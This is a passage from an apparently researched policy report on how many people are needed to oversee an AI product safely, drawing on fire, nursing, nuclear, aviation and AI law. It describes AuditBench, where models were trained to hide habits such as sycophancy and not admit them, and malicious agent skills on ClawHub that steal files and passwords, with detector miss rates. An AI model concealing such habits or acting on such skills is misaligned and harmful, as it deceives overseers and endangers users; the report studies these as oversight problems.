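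NTSB did identify one weakness that another person might have helped with. In 12 accidents, which killed 45 people, it found problems with how operators decided whether a flight should go ahead or how they tracked it afterwards. Major airlines have licensed dispatchers on the ground, who share responsibility for each flight with the captain and can cancel it. NTSB thinks dispatchers could have addressed the problems in all 12 cases. It wants to require them at Part 135 operators too, except those with a single pilot or captain, which would continue without a second opinion.

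### How far the evidence applies to AI

The percentages from fires and hospitals should not be applied directly to AI companies. Firefighters have to carry each hose and search each cubicle, and a nurse can't be at two bedsides at once. In software, one working filter can screen every conversation, and one command can withdraw a bad update for everyone. The command does not run faster if twice as many people can give it. A ratio of users to overseers, like the ratio of patients to nurses, would also be misleading, as the comparison of Character.AI and Chai showed.

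Automation can make the number of responders matter much less. In the computer model of the office building, working sprinklers kept the toxic dose from a medium-growth fire low regardless of crew size. But sprinklers fail in about one fire in 14, and in 65% of those failures somebody had shut the system off, much as ships' crews had disabled their bridge alarms. A small AI team that depends on filters faces the same risk that they will fail or be switched off.

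The benefit of doing several jobs at once carries over better to AI oversight. Suppose a harmful update requires an hour of diagnosis, which one person has to do, and three other jobs of 20 minutes each, such as answering users, contacting the company that supplies the model and saving the logs. One person would need two hours for all of it, and two people would need one. A third person would save no more time, because the diagnosis would still take an hour, just as the fifth firefighter did not shorten the work at the house. A second responder can therefore save a lot of time even when a tenth would save almost none.

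A larger team might diagnose a fault faster if one member recognises it, or more slowly if members have to keep explaining it to one another. The fire experiments didn't test this, because the crews already knew where the fire was. The nursing studies are more relevant, since nurses have to spot a change among many ordinary signs. Nurses with fewer patients were less likely to say they lacked time to do this. But nurses know their patients and can examine them, while an AI overseer often sees only a complaint or a few lines of a log.

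The evidence on fatigue also applies to AI oversight, because fatigue affects judgement as well as muscles. The officers who fell asleep on ships with two watchkeepers were doing almost no physical work at the time.

Patients on the English wards seemed to come to little harm when a ward was short of one registered nurse, but a very small AI team may cope less well with an absence. An average ward had about 12 nursing shifts a day, so one absence removed roughly a twelfth of them, while one absence from a team of three removes a third of the team. Agency nurses also made no measurable difference to deaths, which suggests that hiring outside contractors in an emergency may not help much, because a contractor who has never seen the product would have to learn how it works while it is still harming people.

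## What the law requires of small operators

Regulators in older industries have had to decide how few people are enough without perfect evidence. Some set a minimum crew size in law, while others accept a smaller crew if the operator can show that it can handle the work. Some require a named person in charge or reduce the duties for small firms. AI law has mostly not covered small firms.

### A crew fixed by law

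When an American nuclear plant's only reactor is running, section 50.54(m) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires two licensed senior operators and two licensed operators on every shift. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. While the reactor is shut down, the minimum falls to one of each. Two reactors run from a single control room need five people rather than eight, so the rule allows some sharing of staff.

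The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote this rule after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Until then, according to the NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2024), a plant needed only one licensed person at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. The senior operator could be at home by the telephone at night, as in a software company's on-call rotation. After several studies, the NRC published a minimum crew requirement in July 1983, meant to cover emergencies as well as normal running.

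The NRC's reviewers look for enough licensed staff to fill five shift rotations, which comes to 20 people for one reactor with a crew of four. This matches the earlier calculation that keeping one post staffed at all hours takes about five people.

An inspector can check a fixed number by counting. But the NRC acknowledges that it based these numbers on large water-cooled reactors, and that they could be too high or too low for other designs. The requirement also depends on other rules that determine who counts towards the number. To be licensed, operators must pass an NRC examination that includes a simulator test. Chatbot overseers have no equivalent licence, so if a law required four of them for every popular chatbot, a company could comply by giving four programmers that title.

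### Three operators for twelve reactors

NuScale Power designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from one control room. The table in the fixed rule has no entry for more than two reactors in one control room, and a separate clause would have required a licensed person at the controls for each reactor. NuScale proposed six operators for the whole plant, and the NRC (2023) accepted that number when it certified the design.

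By then NuScale had also tested a three-person crew of two senior operators and one operator. NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021) includes the NRC staff's evaluation of the test. NuScale put crews in a simulator of the 12-module control room and gave them three scenarios, each worse than the accidents the plant is designed to withstand. In one, a reactor core was damaged whatever the crew did. Another combined a severe event on one module with trouble on a second, and the third affected every module at once.

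The crews completed every task except one administrative job with no deadline, which they put aside to deal with a fault. Average workload for the three positions ranged from 10 to 28 on a scale from 0 to 100. The highest single score was 80, for a supervisor's frustration in the scenario where the core damage was unavoidable. The operators averaged 97% on measures of how well they understood the plant's condition and never scored below 90%.

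These are good results from a small test that NuScale ran itself. It chose the operators from an earlier trial by availability, not performance, and gave them 30 hours of simulator training. Only three of the 20 events in the test had come up in that training. NRC staff watched recordings of the trials, and the observers included someone who had not worked on the design. But all three operators began each scenario in the control room, although the plan lets one be elsewhere on the site. The NRC asked about this and accepted NuScale's answer that the third operator would have ample time to return.

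That answer depended on the design. The plant needs no emergency diesel generators and no pumps to inject water into the core after an accident. The safety analysis assumes that the operators do nothing in any accident the plant is designed to withstand. In rarer, worse accidents, only two human actions matter much, and one person can perform either from the control room. The screens show the state of the main safety functions at a glance, and alarms lead directly to the right procedure.

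The NRC made these features conditions of the three-person crew. If a later version of the plant relied on the operators to act quickly, its owner would have to reassess the staffing. The crew also had to be free of other work, so it did not direct refuelling or fight fires, and a separate employee dealt with outside agencies during an emergency. An owner who wants to use three operators must still ask for an exemption, because the 2023 certification provides for six.

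The smaller crew also lost its shift technical advisor, an engineer the NRC had required on every shift after Three Mile Island to give the supervisor an independent opinion. NuScale gave most of the advisor's tasks to the supervisor, with the second senior operator as a backup. The NRC's staff agreed because of the design, the test results and the time the crew would have to telephone an expert. They said better training alone would not have justified the change.

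An AI company could make a similar argument if its product switched itself to a safe mode whenever a filter failed, so that nobody had to act at night, but the argument would be harder to prove. NuScale could list the accidents its plant had to survive, and its operators could read the plant's condition from instruments. OpenAI, by contrast, had no test for sycophancy when its model became sycophantic, so no drill based on its known failures would have covered it.

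Since 29 April 2026, companies have been able to choose a newer set of nuclear rules, Part 53, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Part 53 has no staffing table. Its section *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires the applicant to propose the number of operators, support it with analysis of how people will do the work, and get the NRC's approval. *Facility licensee requirements* then requires the owner to keep to the approved staffing until it has certified that the plant has permanently shut down and that the fuel has been permanently removed from the reactor.

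Some reactor designs can meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that these plants may use operators who hold a general licence instead of individual ones. Someone must still monitor the reactor continuously, be able to shut it down immediately from wherever they are, and have an engineer to consult. A company of seven running a chatbot could provide immediate shutdown and access to an engineer if its staff took turns on call, but it could not keep someone awake to watch the chatbot at all hours.

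The NRC is moving further from fixed requirements. Its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let owners of plants under the older rules offer their own performance-based criteria in place of some prescriptive ones.

### A named person and a deputy

Under Article 15 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer needs only one person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person makes sure that the company checks its devices before release, keeps the technical documents up to date, monitors the devices after sale and reports serious incidents. According to the regulation's preamble, the purpose is to have someone with suitable qualifications supervise this work from inside the company. The person can qualify with a relevant degree and one year's experience, or with four years' experience and no degree.

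A firm with fewer than 50 employees, and either a turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million, may use someone outside its staff as the responsible person, provided that person is "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. The manufacturer must not penalise the responsible person for doing the job properly, whether or not they are an employee. That protection would be valuable to a reviewer in a tiny AI company whose boss built the feature under review.

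The rule requires a company to have this person, but it doesn't ensure that the person has enough time. A consultant with 20 clients and a 40-hour week has two hours a week for each. That may be enough for a company that makes simple bandages but far too little for one whose chatbot changes every few days. A company that sells a chatbot to treat depression in the EU would probably need such a person, because the law counts software intended for treatment as a medical device. A company selling an AI friend would not, even if many of its users were depressed.

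Medicines law goes further by requiring companies to plan for absence. A company that sells a medicine in the EU must always have a qualified person in charge of monitoring side effects, and must put in writing who takes over when that person is away. Under the European Medicines Agency's guidance, the qualified person is a contact point for regulators 24 hours a day, which one person can't sustain for long without a deputy. These rules apply to companies with one product as well as to multinationals.

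The EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires at least two people to direct a bank. Supervisors call this the four-eyes principle. It is meant to prevent important decisions from depending on one person's judgement, and it also leaves someone in charge if one director falls ill. EU law on investment firms has a similar rule but lets countries license a firm run by one person if the firm makes other arrangements for sound management and for its clients' interests.

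### Aviation rules for a company of one

American aviation law imposes most duties on all firms alike but lets them carry out those duties in different ways. Charter and sightseeing operators must set up a safety management system, a formal way of finding hazards and checking that the precautions against them work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Management Systems* requires the system to suit the "size, scope, and complexity" of the organisation. An airline might need a department and a database, while a company with two aircraft could use a shared notebook and a monthly meeting.

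Some duties make no sense for a pilot who works alone, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) excuses such pilots from 13 provisions. A lone pilot needn't run a confidential reporting system for employees, announce the safety policy to the rest of the company, or write rules for disciplining staff. *Significant Part 5 Changes*, an FAA summary, shows that the agency added these exceptions in the final rule. The FAA also gave existing operators 36 months to comply instead of 24, until 28 May 2027.

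The core of the system still applies to a lone pilot, who must look for hazards, assess the risk and decide whether it is acceptable before making a change. The pilot must also investigate incidents, audit the operation and tell other companies about hazards they could fix. One person can do all of this, although the pilot is then auditing his or her own work.

The FAA's exceptions apply only if a single pilot performs every function needed for safe operation. An organisation loses them once a second person performs safety functions (FAA, 2025). By the same logic, an AI company of seven would have to run a confidential reporting system, although confidentiality would be hard to maintain because the founder could probably guess who had written most of the reports.

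The exceptions also free a lone pilot from having to say who will take over in an emergency or what employees should do, since there is nobody else to involve. The law accepts the pilot as a single point of failure. This is easier to defend in aviation than for a chatbot, because flights are cancelled when the only pilot is grounded, while a chatbot keeps responding to users when its only overseer is ill.

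### Where AI law draws its lines

The EU's Digital Services Act covers websites and apps that carry users' content. It exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets from most of its duties for online platforms. According to the Act's preamble, the exemption is meant to avoid disproportionate burdens. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the heaviest duties. They must have a compliance department that is independent of the business, with enough authority and resources, and must publish how many people moderate content in each EU language.

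American states have set much higher thresholds for their AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same revenue figure, and Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, take effect in January 2027.

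The EU's AI Act bases these duties on the model rather than the company's income. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer, whatever the company's size, to assess that risk and report serious incidents. The table shows how these laws and two others would apply to a company with seven employees whose companion app has a million users, some of them in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. The company rents its model from a large developer and earns $4 million a year.

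| Law | Who has the main duties | Deadlines | Does it reach the company of seven? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports in 72 hours | No |
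| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Incident reports in 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No |
| EU AI Act, chatbots | Any provider | None for incidents | Yes, it must make clear that users are talking to an AI |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosts of users' content, with fewer duties for small firms | Prompt report of suspected crimes that threaten life | Only the basic duties, and only if it hosts users' content |
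| California SB 243 | Any operator of a companion chatbot | Yearly report from July 2027 | Yes |

CHAI, a companion app with about 10 million users and $40 million in revenue, is far below the American revenue threshold of $500 million. It earned roughly $4 per user. At that rate, a companion app would need 125 million users to reach the threshold, and it would still be exempt if it had never trained a frontier model.

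If the company lets users publish the characters they create, the Digital Services Act requires it to handle reports of illegal content and to explain why it removes content. But because the company is small, it is exempt from the Act's duties to run an internal complaints system, prioritize reports from trusted flaggers and protect children on the platform.

California's SB 243 has no exemption for small firms because it regulates a kind of product. An operator must have a procedure to stop its chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. Three of the four companion apps that answered eSafety did not make such referrals. New York has a similar law on companion apps. Privacy law also applies to the smallest firms, and the EU's rules give any company 72 hours to report a serious leak of personal data.

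A 72-hour deadline is tight for a team that keeps office hours. If a programmer discovers a leak at 5 p.m. on Friday and everyone goes home until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours will have passed, leaving one working day to find out what happened and write the report. At a large developer, somebody could work on it over the weekend.

### Laws that require documents but not staff

None of these AI laws sets a minimum number of safety staff, even for the largest companies. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, so a company with a safety team of three could comply if it promised no more than three people could deliver. Illinois's audits might reveal that a team is too small to do what the company promised, but not that the company promised too little.

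The laws also define incidents narrowly. The definition in California's SB 53 covers events such as a catastrophe caused by a model, or a death from losing control of one. It would not normally cover a chatbot encouraging a single user to kill himself, so even OpenAI would not have to report that under the law.

Europe comes closer to regulating staff. Developers can sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to giving the people responsible for systemic risks adequate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power, but the code sets no amounts. Under the code, small and medium-sized firms should have simpler ways to comply and may be exempt from some reporting. This resembles the aviation approach, but few small firms develop models powerful enough to come under the systemic-risk part of the code.

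The AI Act sets a minimum number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Lawmakers set this minimum because a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. For other high-risk systems, the Act requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but sets no minimum number.

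### Should small firms be exempt?

The best argument for exempting small firms is that compliance takes them about as much work as it takes large ones. Suppose a law requires 500 hours of documentation a year. If each employee works 1,800 hours, a company of seven would spend about 4% of its time on this, and a company of 5,000 would spend less than 0.01%. The smaller company might find those hours by cutting back on red-teaming or on reading users' reports, which could make the product less safe.

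Small crews may also falsify records when they can't meet the rules, as the Danio's crew did with its working hours. A tiny AI company might copy a safety framework from the internet and never read it again. The American thresholds are also reasonable for the dangers they address, because a firm that rents a chatbot model is much less likely than its supplier to create a new way to make a biological weapon.

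A company's size is a poor guide to how many people its product can hurt. When most products needed factories or call centres, a firm with few employees usually had few customers. Seven people can now serve a million users, yet an exemption based on staff or revenue treats them like a business with few customers. The exemption may also discourage hiring, since a firm that stays below the threshold avoids duties its larger competitors have. If a small company builds a companion chatbot on another firm's model, the model supplier's own tests may not help much, because the small company writes the character's instructions and may choose what to filter.

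Evidence from older exemptions is inconclusive. RAND doubted that inspecting the smallest American workplaces would have prevented many deaths. But an exemption from reporting can hide the evidence needed to judge whether it is safe. There is no accident rate for single-pilot operators, for example, which shows how little regulators may know about the smallest firms.

A better threshold would depend on how burdensome each duty is. Companies of any size can refer suicidal users to a helpline, publish an address for safety reports and name a deputy who can withdraw a model, so these duties could apply to all of them. Long risk assessments and outside audits could apply only above a certain number of users, as the heaviest duties in the Digital Services Act do. A user threshold would be harder to apply to open-source projects such as OpenClaw, whose maintainers can't reliably count the people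 running their software.

Regulators could follow NuScale's case on staffing and ask a company with many users to demonstrate that its team can handle a night when things go wrong. Operators of chemical plants do much the same under a British method for assessing staffing. A company of seven might pass with a well-designed product and a good rota. If it failed, it could hire more people, limit what the product does, or limit how many people may use it.

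## What automation and outside help can take over

A company that can't afford more overseers may be able to pass some of the work to software or outsiders. Software already screens conversations, sorts reports and attacks models to find faults, and suppliers, contractors and volunteers can do work that a company of seven doesn't have time for. This help also creates work, because someone has to deal with what the filters flag and the testers find.

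### How much work a filter leaves

A filter can block a message by itself, but it may also flag doubtful or dangerous conversations for a person to read. The time people then need is

human work = cases × share flagged × minutes per flag

Suppose a product has a million conversations a day, its filter flags 0.1% of them, and each conversation takes three minutes to review. Reviewing the flagged conversations would take 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 3 = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours a day, compared with 50,000 hours for all of them. The table shows how many people the flagged conversations would require if each person works 40 hours a week and is away for seven weeks a year.

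| Share flagged | Flags a day | Hours of review a day | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 500 | About 100 |
| 28% | 280,000 | 14,000 | About 2,800 |

The last row is plausible. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) compared three ready-made filters on the same therapy sessions. Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, OpenAI's filter 2% and Meta's Llama Guard 3 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for specialised advice, which therapists routinely give. Ordinary chats would trigger fewer flags, but a company could multiply its workload by leaving on a category it doesn't need.

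The easiest way to fit the work to a small team is to make the filter less sensitive. At 0.01%, one reviewer could almost keep up, but the filter would miss more dangerous conversations. Suppose 200 of the million conversations are dangerous. If the sensitive setting catches 160 of them and the less sensitive one catches 60, the less sensitive setting saves the team 45 hours a day but misses 140 dangerous conversations instead of 40.

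*Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a study of a mental-health chatbot in which an AI model judged each session four times. At first, clinicians reviewed every session that the model flagged at least once. This soon produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing, so the researchers made the system less sensitive for the next batch by requiring three flags out of four.

Clinicians in the same study also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them. A small company could use the same check to find out what its filter misses. If reviewers find no missed harm in n conversations, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate of missed harm is below 3 ÷ n. For 600 conversations, the limit is 0.5%, and reading them at three minutes each takes 30 hours. But at a million conversations a day, 0.5% is 5,000 a day, so a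 clean sample of that size only rules out a very bad filter. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would mean reading 30,000 conversations, which would take 1,500 hours.

Some operators don't do even basic checks. Chub AI and Nomi kept no error rates for their tools, and Chai told eSafety only whether each tool's error rate was high, medium or low. Chub AI used only a list of banned words and phrases to screen prompts for new child abuse material. It didn't screen outputs, relying instead on models it believed were less likely to produce adult content. A company that doesn't measure its tools' error rates can't tell whether a low number of flags means that users are behaving well or that the filter has stopped working.

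### What the model's supplier provides

A company that rents its model also gets whatever safety training the supplier gave it. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far this protects teenagers, using 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots of the kind companies can rent. The chatbots failed the safety criteria 43.3% of the time by default and 24.9% when the system prompt took account of teenage users. One person can write such a prompt in an afternoon, so it is well worth a small team's time, but a quarter of the checks still failed. Without the prompt, most of the chatbots became worse at staying within safe limits on diagnosis, medication and drug misuse when the teenager argued with them. Failures in those areas rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

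Some companies also outsource filtering. An outside partner hosted one of Chai's models and ran its safety checks. The partner checked only what users typed, although Chai told eSafety that this blocked harmful outputs "at the infrastructure level". Nobody checked the model's answers, so a harmful answer to an innocent question could get through.

If a company rents its chatbot and filter from the same supplier, one outage can stop both. If both are versions of the same model, the filter may miss the same harmful messages that the chatbot misses. A filter from another maker would share fewer of the chatbot's failures. The company can also program its product to show a fixed message and a helpline number whenever the filter fails to respond, which works even when all the staff are asleep.

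The supplier's staff may not be available at night either. A large customer can pay for overnight support, but a small one may have to wait for office hours in another time zone, so it needs its own way to switch models or turn off the feature.

### OpenClaw's marketplace

OpenClaw's users extend the assistant with skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a task. They share skills on a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill can use the assistant's access to files and passwords, so a malicious one can steal them. An outside audit early in 2026 found hundreds that tried to do something like this. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) counted 67,453 skills at the end of May, far too many for the maintainers to read.

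Software therefore makes the initial decision. Under the system OpenClaw announced, ClawHub approves skills that look benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. By the end of May, an AI model was making this decision using the results of three scanners. It classed 206 skills as malicious and 25,504, or 37.8%, as suspicious. Checking all the suspicious ones at three minutes each would take one person 32 weeks, and three minutes is hardly enough to read a page of instructions and the accompanying code. ClawHub avoids most of that work by leaving the decision about suspicious skills to users, who are usually less able to judge them.

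The three scanners look for different things and rarely agreed. At least one of them flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%. Of the skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal, which combines about 70 antivirus engines, flagged 72.8%. SkillSpector, made by the chip company Nvidia, looks for excessive permissions and misleading descriptions, and it flagged only 6.8% of them. *Context Matters* (2026) found similar disagreement among five scanners on another marketplace, where all five flagged only 33 of 27,111 skills. A team that relies on one scanner will miss whatever that scanner misses, but checking every skill flagged by any of the three would mean reviewing more than half the marketplace.

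Koc and colleagues, who work for Nvidia and OpenClaw's foundation, warn that agreement between SkillSpector and the final verdict can mislead, because both rely on language models and may make the same mistake. They suggest that people should judge the disputed cases.

In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of six detectors on 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. The table shows some of the results, including those for all three detectors ClawHub was using by then. The costs cover only AI model use.

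| Detector | AI model behind it | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged | Cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | None | 92.6% | 0% | None |
| Nvidia's SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 31.3% | 7.0% | $0.003 |
| Nvidia's SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% | $0.16 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | DeepSeek-V4 | 20.2% | 7.3% | $0.02 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% | $0.55 |
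| skill-vetter, a community tool | Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% | $0.001 |
| skill-vetter, a community tool | GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% | $0.51 |

Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had the best overall result and was one of the cheapest combinations. The same tool with GPT-5.4 raised nearly five times as many false alarms, so changing only the model can overwhelm the reviewers. Many mistakes came from wrongly assessing what the tools had detected. Tencent's tool had 412 misses across three models, and in 324 of them it had detected the threat and then dismissed it. Other detectors blocked a telephone-booking skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued the key, which is how logging in normally works.

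Even the best detector, skill-vetter, would raise mostly false alarms on ClawHub, because malicious skills are rare there. If 206 of the 67,453 skills are malicious, it would catch about 192 and wrongly flag about 4,200 harmless ones. The scan would cost about $80, but reading the flagged skills at 15 minutes each would take about 1,100 hours. Skill-vetter's false-alarm rate on ClawHub might be lower than in the test, which included some harmless skills that earlier researchers had mistaken for malicious ones.

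People whose work a scanner wrongly flags tend to complain. In one month, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub. OpenClaw says that about 460 of them, or roughly two thirds, were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious. At 15 minutes each, the appeals would take 115 hours, or most of one full-time job. That is still little work for screening tens of thousands of skills. But appeals reveal only false alarms, since the author of a malicious skill has no reason to complain when a scanner lets it through.

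### Can AI audit a model or sort reports?

Unlike a filter, which looks for known kinds of harm, an auditor has to find out what is wrong with a model without knowing what to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested in *AuditBench* whether AI can do this job. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as trying to make users emotionally attached, and not to admit it. An AI auditor questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its habit, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. On the versions hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

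Results varied widely between habits. Using only chat, the auditor detected an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users who were wrong in only 17. That second habit closely resembles the sycophancy OpenAI missed in April 2025. Giving the auditor transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, raised detection of the agreeing habit from 17 runs to 41 but lowered detection of the concern for animals from 60 to 37, because the auditor followed Petri's leads and explored less. Somebody therefore has to choose the tools and work out which of the auditor's ten guesses is correct. The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might do better. In an earlier exercise, three of four human teams found a hidden objective, but the exercise tested only one model.

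Sorting reports seems easier, and OpenClaw already uses AI for part of it. Its bot ClawSweeper reviews and comments on every open issue and proposed code change each week, and suggests closing one only if the evidence is strong, according to Ecosyste.ms' *clawsweeper.bot* (2026). Other scanners, including OpenAI's Codex Security, check code for weaknesses before maintainers accept it. The team also wrote down what the software is and isn't meant to guarantee. Maintainers can cite that document when they close a bad security report, but they had to agree on its contents themselves.

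AI is less reliable at judging urgency. Every model tested in *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) overestimated the urgency of security flaws more often than it underestimated it. Overestimating is the safer error, but it doesn't shorten the queue for the few people who handle urgent cases. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) compared eight models' severity ratings for 240 reports with the ratings that the software makers and the people who filed the reports had agreed on, and found that the models' errors followed patterns. Asking the same model again won't remove such errors.

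Anthropic's scanner overstated the severity of most of the 45 vulnerabilities it reported to curl in November 2026. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last was completely wrong; its suggested fix would have created the weakness it described. The scanner had found real defects in 41 of the 45 cases, but the maintainers took days to establish that most of them mattered little.

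AI has done better on serious flaws. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had rated thousands of suspected flaws in open-source software as high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. But by 22 May maintainers had patched only 75 of about 530 serious flaws reported to them, partly because many reports were recent. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Five months into the project, only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, according to the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic says that human checking is what limits the pace.

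### Contractors, bounties and lent engineers

Contractors can supply that kind of human attention. Most of Character.AI's moderators, for example, were on contract. A moderation firm that serves several apps can share one night shift among them, so each gets cover that would otherwise take about five employees. The contractors need clear rules and either permission to suspend a feature or the phone number of someone who can.

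Hired testers can similarly provide a language or medical knowledge for a few days, but the company's own staff have to understand and fix what they find. In June 2026 an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, finished a week of examining curl's code. *Daniel's week* for June 12, 2026 reports that the review produced 22 issues, one of which the maintainers treated as a confirmed vulnerability. They already had 17 other vulnerabilities waiting to be announced. The previous autumn, two companies' AI tools had produced 809 possible issues in curl. Stenberg wrote when his team reached the end of the list that about 15% were real problems. The maintainers fixed roughly 120 faults, which were worth fixing, but they also had to reject nearly 700 false leads.

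Bug bounties have the same drawback on a larger scale, as curl found before it ended its rewards. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Copilot or Culprit?* that Google and the bounty platform HackerOne also suspended some of their reporting channels. Curl briefly stopped using HackerOne and took reports on GitHub instead. Stenberg called that move a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, without the rewards. This suggests that a good system for handling reports can be worth keeping without a bounty.

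Engineers who stay long enough to fix things are more useful. Tencent gave OpenClaw full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub, and a direct line to its own security team. Nvidia contributed engineers' time, and OpenAI supplies the computing for the project's AI tools. Most of the other maintainers have day jobs, but they take calls at odd hours when something serious happens. Few projects could expect so much help, and a companion app with seven employees would probably have to pay for all of it. These companies have a commercial interest in a famous assistant, and they could reassign their engineers if that interest faded.

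### Can three people do the work of thirty?

In the model from *The Novelty Bottleneck*, five engineers with AI agents can match fifty, and at that ratio three people could do the work of thirty. That ratio greatly understates what automation can do in screening conversations. Thirty people could read only about 3,000 conversations a day at three minutes each, while a filter can screen a million.

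The claim is much weaker for oversight as a whole. If people still have to do a share h of the original work, each person's output can rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ h, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. A tenfold gain requires AI to remove at least 90% of all the work, after counting any new work it creates. The table applies this limit to an imaginary team of thirty that works 1,200 hours a week, assuming AI removes 95% of the work in the three largest jobs.

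| Job | Hours a week without AI | Hours a week with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading flagged conversations | 600 | 30 |
| Sorting users' reports | 200 | 10 |
| Routine testing | 200 | 10 |
| Hard cases and appeals | 100 | 100 |
| Handling incidents and informing users | 60 | 60 |
| Checking and adjusting the tools | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 1,200 | 270 |

The remaining 270 hours are enough work for seven people. That is a large reduction, but for three people to be enough, AI would also have to take over more than half of the last three jobs. Those jobs are the hardest to delegate. A filter can flag a user who seems to be planning violence, but a person has to decide whether to call the police and answer for the decision if it is wrong.

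The 95% also seems too high, judging by the error rates of today's auditors and scanners. Across 101 open-source projects, Liu and colleagues found signs of AI in only 3.40% of maintainers' replies to bug reports in 2026, up from 0.07% in 2024, though some maintainers may use AI without saying so. AI can also add to maintainers' work. They rejected 23.53% of the AI-generated demonstrations meant to reproduce a bug, compared with 5.14% of the others, and had to examine each one before rejecting it.

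Some of the extra output comes from longer hours. One OpenClaw maintainer told GitHub that agents let him get back to playing with his children, but another had seen people realise they could do a week's work in a night by going without sleep. Someone who has not slept is in poor shape to judge a dangerous conversation the next morning.

If better tools cut the 270 hours to 120, three people could manage the work. But the team would still have to cover all 168 hours of the week, which three people can't do within Google's on-call limit.

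## How to test whether a team is too small

Adding up working hours can show that three people are too few to cover a week, but not whether a particular team would stop a particular emergency in time. British chemical companies have had a test for this since 2001. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had noticed plants cutting their operating crews. It worried that the remaining operators could manage an ordinary day but not an emergency, so it paid the consultancy Entec to devise a test that both companies and inspectors could use (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001).

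Assessors choose several emergencies. For each one, they work out whether the people on duty could detect it, diagnose it and bring the plant to a safe state before the emergency got out of control. If not, the present arrangement is unsafe. The method can show that a crew is too small but not how many people would be enough, so a crew that passes isn't necessarily the right size. A company that fails can respond without hiring anyone, by installing a better alarm or an automatic shutdown, or by giving some of the crew's tasks to someone else. It then takes the test again.

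### Choosing the emergencies

The result depends heavily on which emergencies the assessors choose. Brabazon and Conlin recommend covering three kinds: the worst accidents, which would affect people outside the site; incidents that would escalate if nobody stepped in; and smaller upsets that keep operators very busy. Sites can find candidates in their own incident reports. They may have to test the same leak at noon and at 3 a.m., because fewer people are around at night. HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards* likewise warns companies not to staff only for normal operation.

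Each scenario needs enough detail for the assessors to assign times to its events. They write down who is on duty, where each person is when the trouble starts, who could come to help, and how fast the danger grows. For a gas leak, they also specify where the pipe breaks, how much gas escapes, and which way the wind is blowing.

### Six principles and eight trees

The first half of the test, the physical assessment, rests on six principles:

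1. Skilled operators watch the process at all times and can intervene.
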